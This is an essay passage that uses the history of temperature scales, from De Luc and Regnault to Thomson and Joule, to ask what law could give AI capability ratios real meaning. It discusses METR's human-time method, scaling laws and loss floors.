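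In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should reach 50, and mercury came closest to the expected readings. But this assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made fewer assumptions by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better.

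Regnault's test could eliminate bad thermometers, but establishing a ratio between temperatures required a theory of heat engines, which take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest into something cold. Sadi Carnot had argued that the best possible engine's performance depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this idea to define a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through one degree would yield the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

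Thomson's first temperature scale was the logarithm of the one we use today, so it had no lowest temperature and nothing on it could be twice as hot as anything else. By 1854 he and James Joule had redefined temperature so that the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine running between them takes in to the heat it releases. An engine running between boiling and freezing water takes in 1.366 joules for every joule it releases, which is why those temperatures are 373 and 273 kelvin.

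The argument from transformation applies here too. The two scales describe the same engines, and a physicist could keep using the logarithmic one. But "twice as hot" now referred to a definite fact, a ratio between amounts of heat. Amounts of heat add up, and their ratio is the same for every perfect engine, whatever its working material. The new scale also agreed closely with air thermometers and kept the gas laws simple.

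Because nobody could build a perfect engine, Joule and Thomson forced gases through a porous plug and used the small temperature changes to work out how far real gases depart from ideal ones. They measured those changes with existing, imperfect thermometers, then used the results to correct the thermometers. Chang calls this kind of gradual self-correction epistemic iteration.

When we say that one thing is twice as hot as another, we are making claims about heat and work as well as predicting thermometer readings. A law that similarly related capability to other quantities could give a capability ratio content beyond task outcomes.

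### What law could do this for capability?

Such a law would have to relate success on tasks to an additive quantity that isn't itself a task outcome. The relation would also have to be the same for different kinds of systems and tasks, as Carnot's is for different kinds of engines.

METR tries to make such a connection using human time. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring". Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from task outcomes, work out how difficulty depends on an external measure such as human time, and express each system's ability in units of that measure. The method works only if the measure means the same thing for every task and predicts difficulty well. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole, but tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty. The relation between human time and difficulty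 is therefore a useful average, unlike Carnot's law, which holds for every perfect engine.

Scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, are a more promising candidate. Lewis suggests that effective compute might be a clue to a counterpart to Carnot's engine. Amounts of compute can be added, and so can prediction errors measured in bits, because the number of bits needed to encode two texts one after the other is the sum of the numbers needed for each. The relation between compute and error is also unusually smooth.

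One difficulty is that we have to measure a model's loss from a floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, and we can only estimate that floor. Suppose A's loss is 2.0 bits per token and B's is 1.9. If the floor is 1.7, A's loss above the floor is 1.5 times B's. If the floor is 1.8, it is twice B's. Scientists once estimated absolute zero in a similar way, by extending graphs of gas volume against temperature until the volume reached zero. Different gases gave nearly the same temperature, but the floor for text varies because some writing is more predictable.

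Another difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible way to train a model. Carnot's argument sets a limit that no engine can beat, whereas AI developers keep finding recipes that need less compute. This matters because compute ratios can change with the recipe. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so the compute ratio between two levels of performance depends on which design we use to measure it.

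We would also need a law connecting loss with task performance. A model can become much better at difficult mathematics by learning to reason at length, without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

Researchers could choose several very different training recipes and measure how much compute each one needs to match A and to match B. If matching B always took ten times as much compute as matching A, whichever recipe they used and whether they compared the systems on coding, mathematics or law, then ten would be a fact about A and B, and we could reasonably call B ten times as capable. Someone who preferred a logarithmic scale could say that B was one unit more capable, as Thomson might have done in 1848, and would be reporting the same fact. But if A is better at law and B is better at coding, there is no such constant ratio, because matching B would take more compute than matching A for coding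 and less for law.

Lewis doubts that the measurement of AI capability will develop as the measurement of temperature did. People broadly agreed about what was hot and cold, and thermometers had fixed points such as the freezing point of water. The liquids in thermometers also expanded roughly evenly, whereas one chart of AI progress is a straight line and another is an exponential curve.

Disagreement between instruments doesn't by itself show that there is no real quantity to measure, though. Water was a poor thermometer liquid because it contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so it puts temperatures near freezing in the wrong order. Scientists could reject it because they had ways to test one thermometer against another. Regnault's requirement is easy to apply to AI because it only requires two versions of the same measure to agree. METR's two sets of tasks don't yet meet it, since they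 gave very different ratios for GPT-5 and GPT-4.
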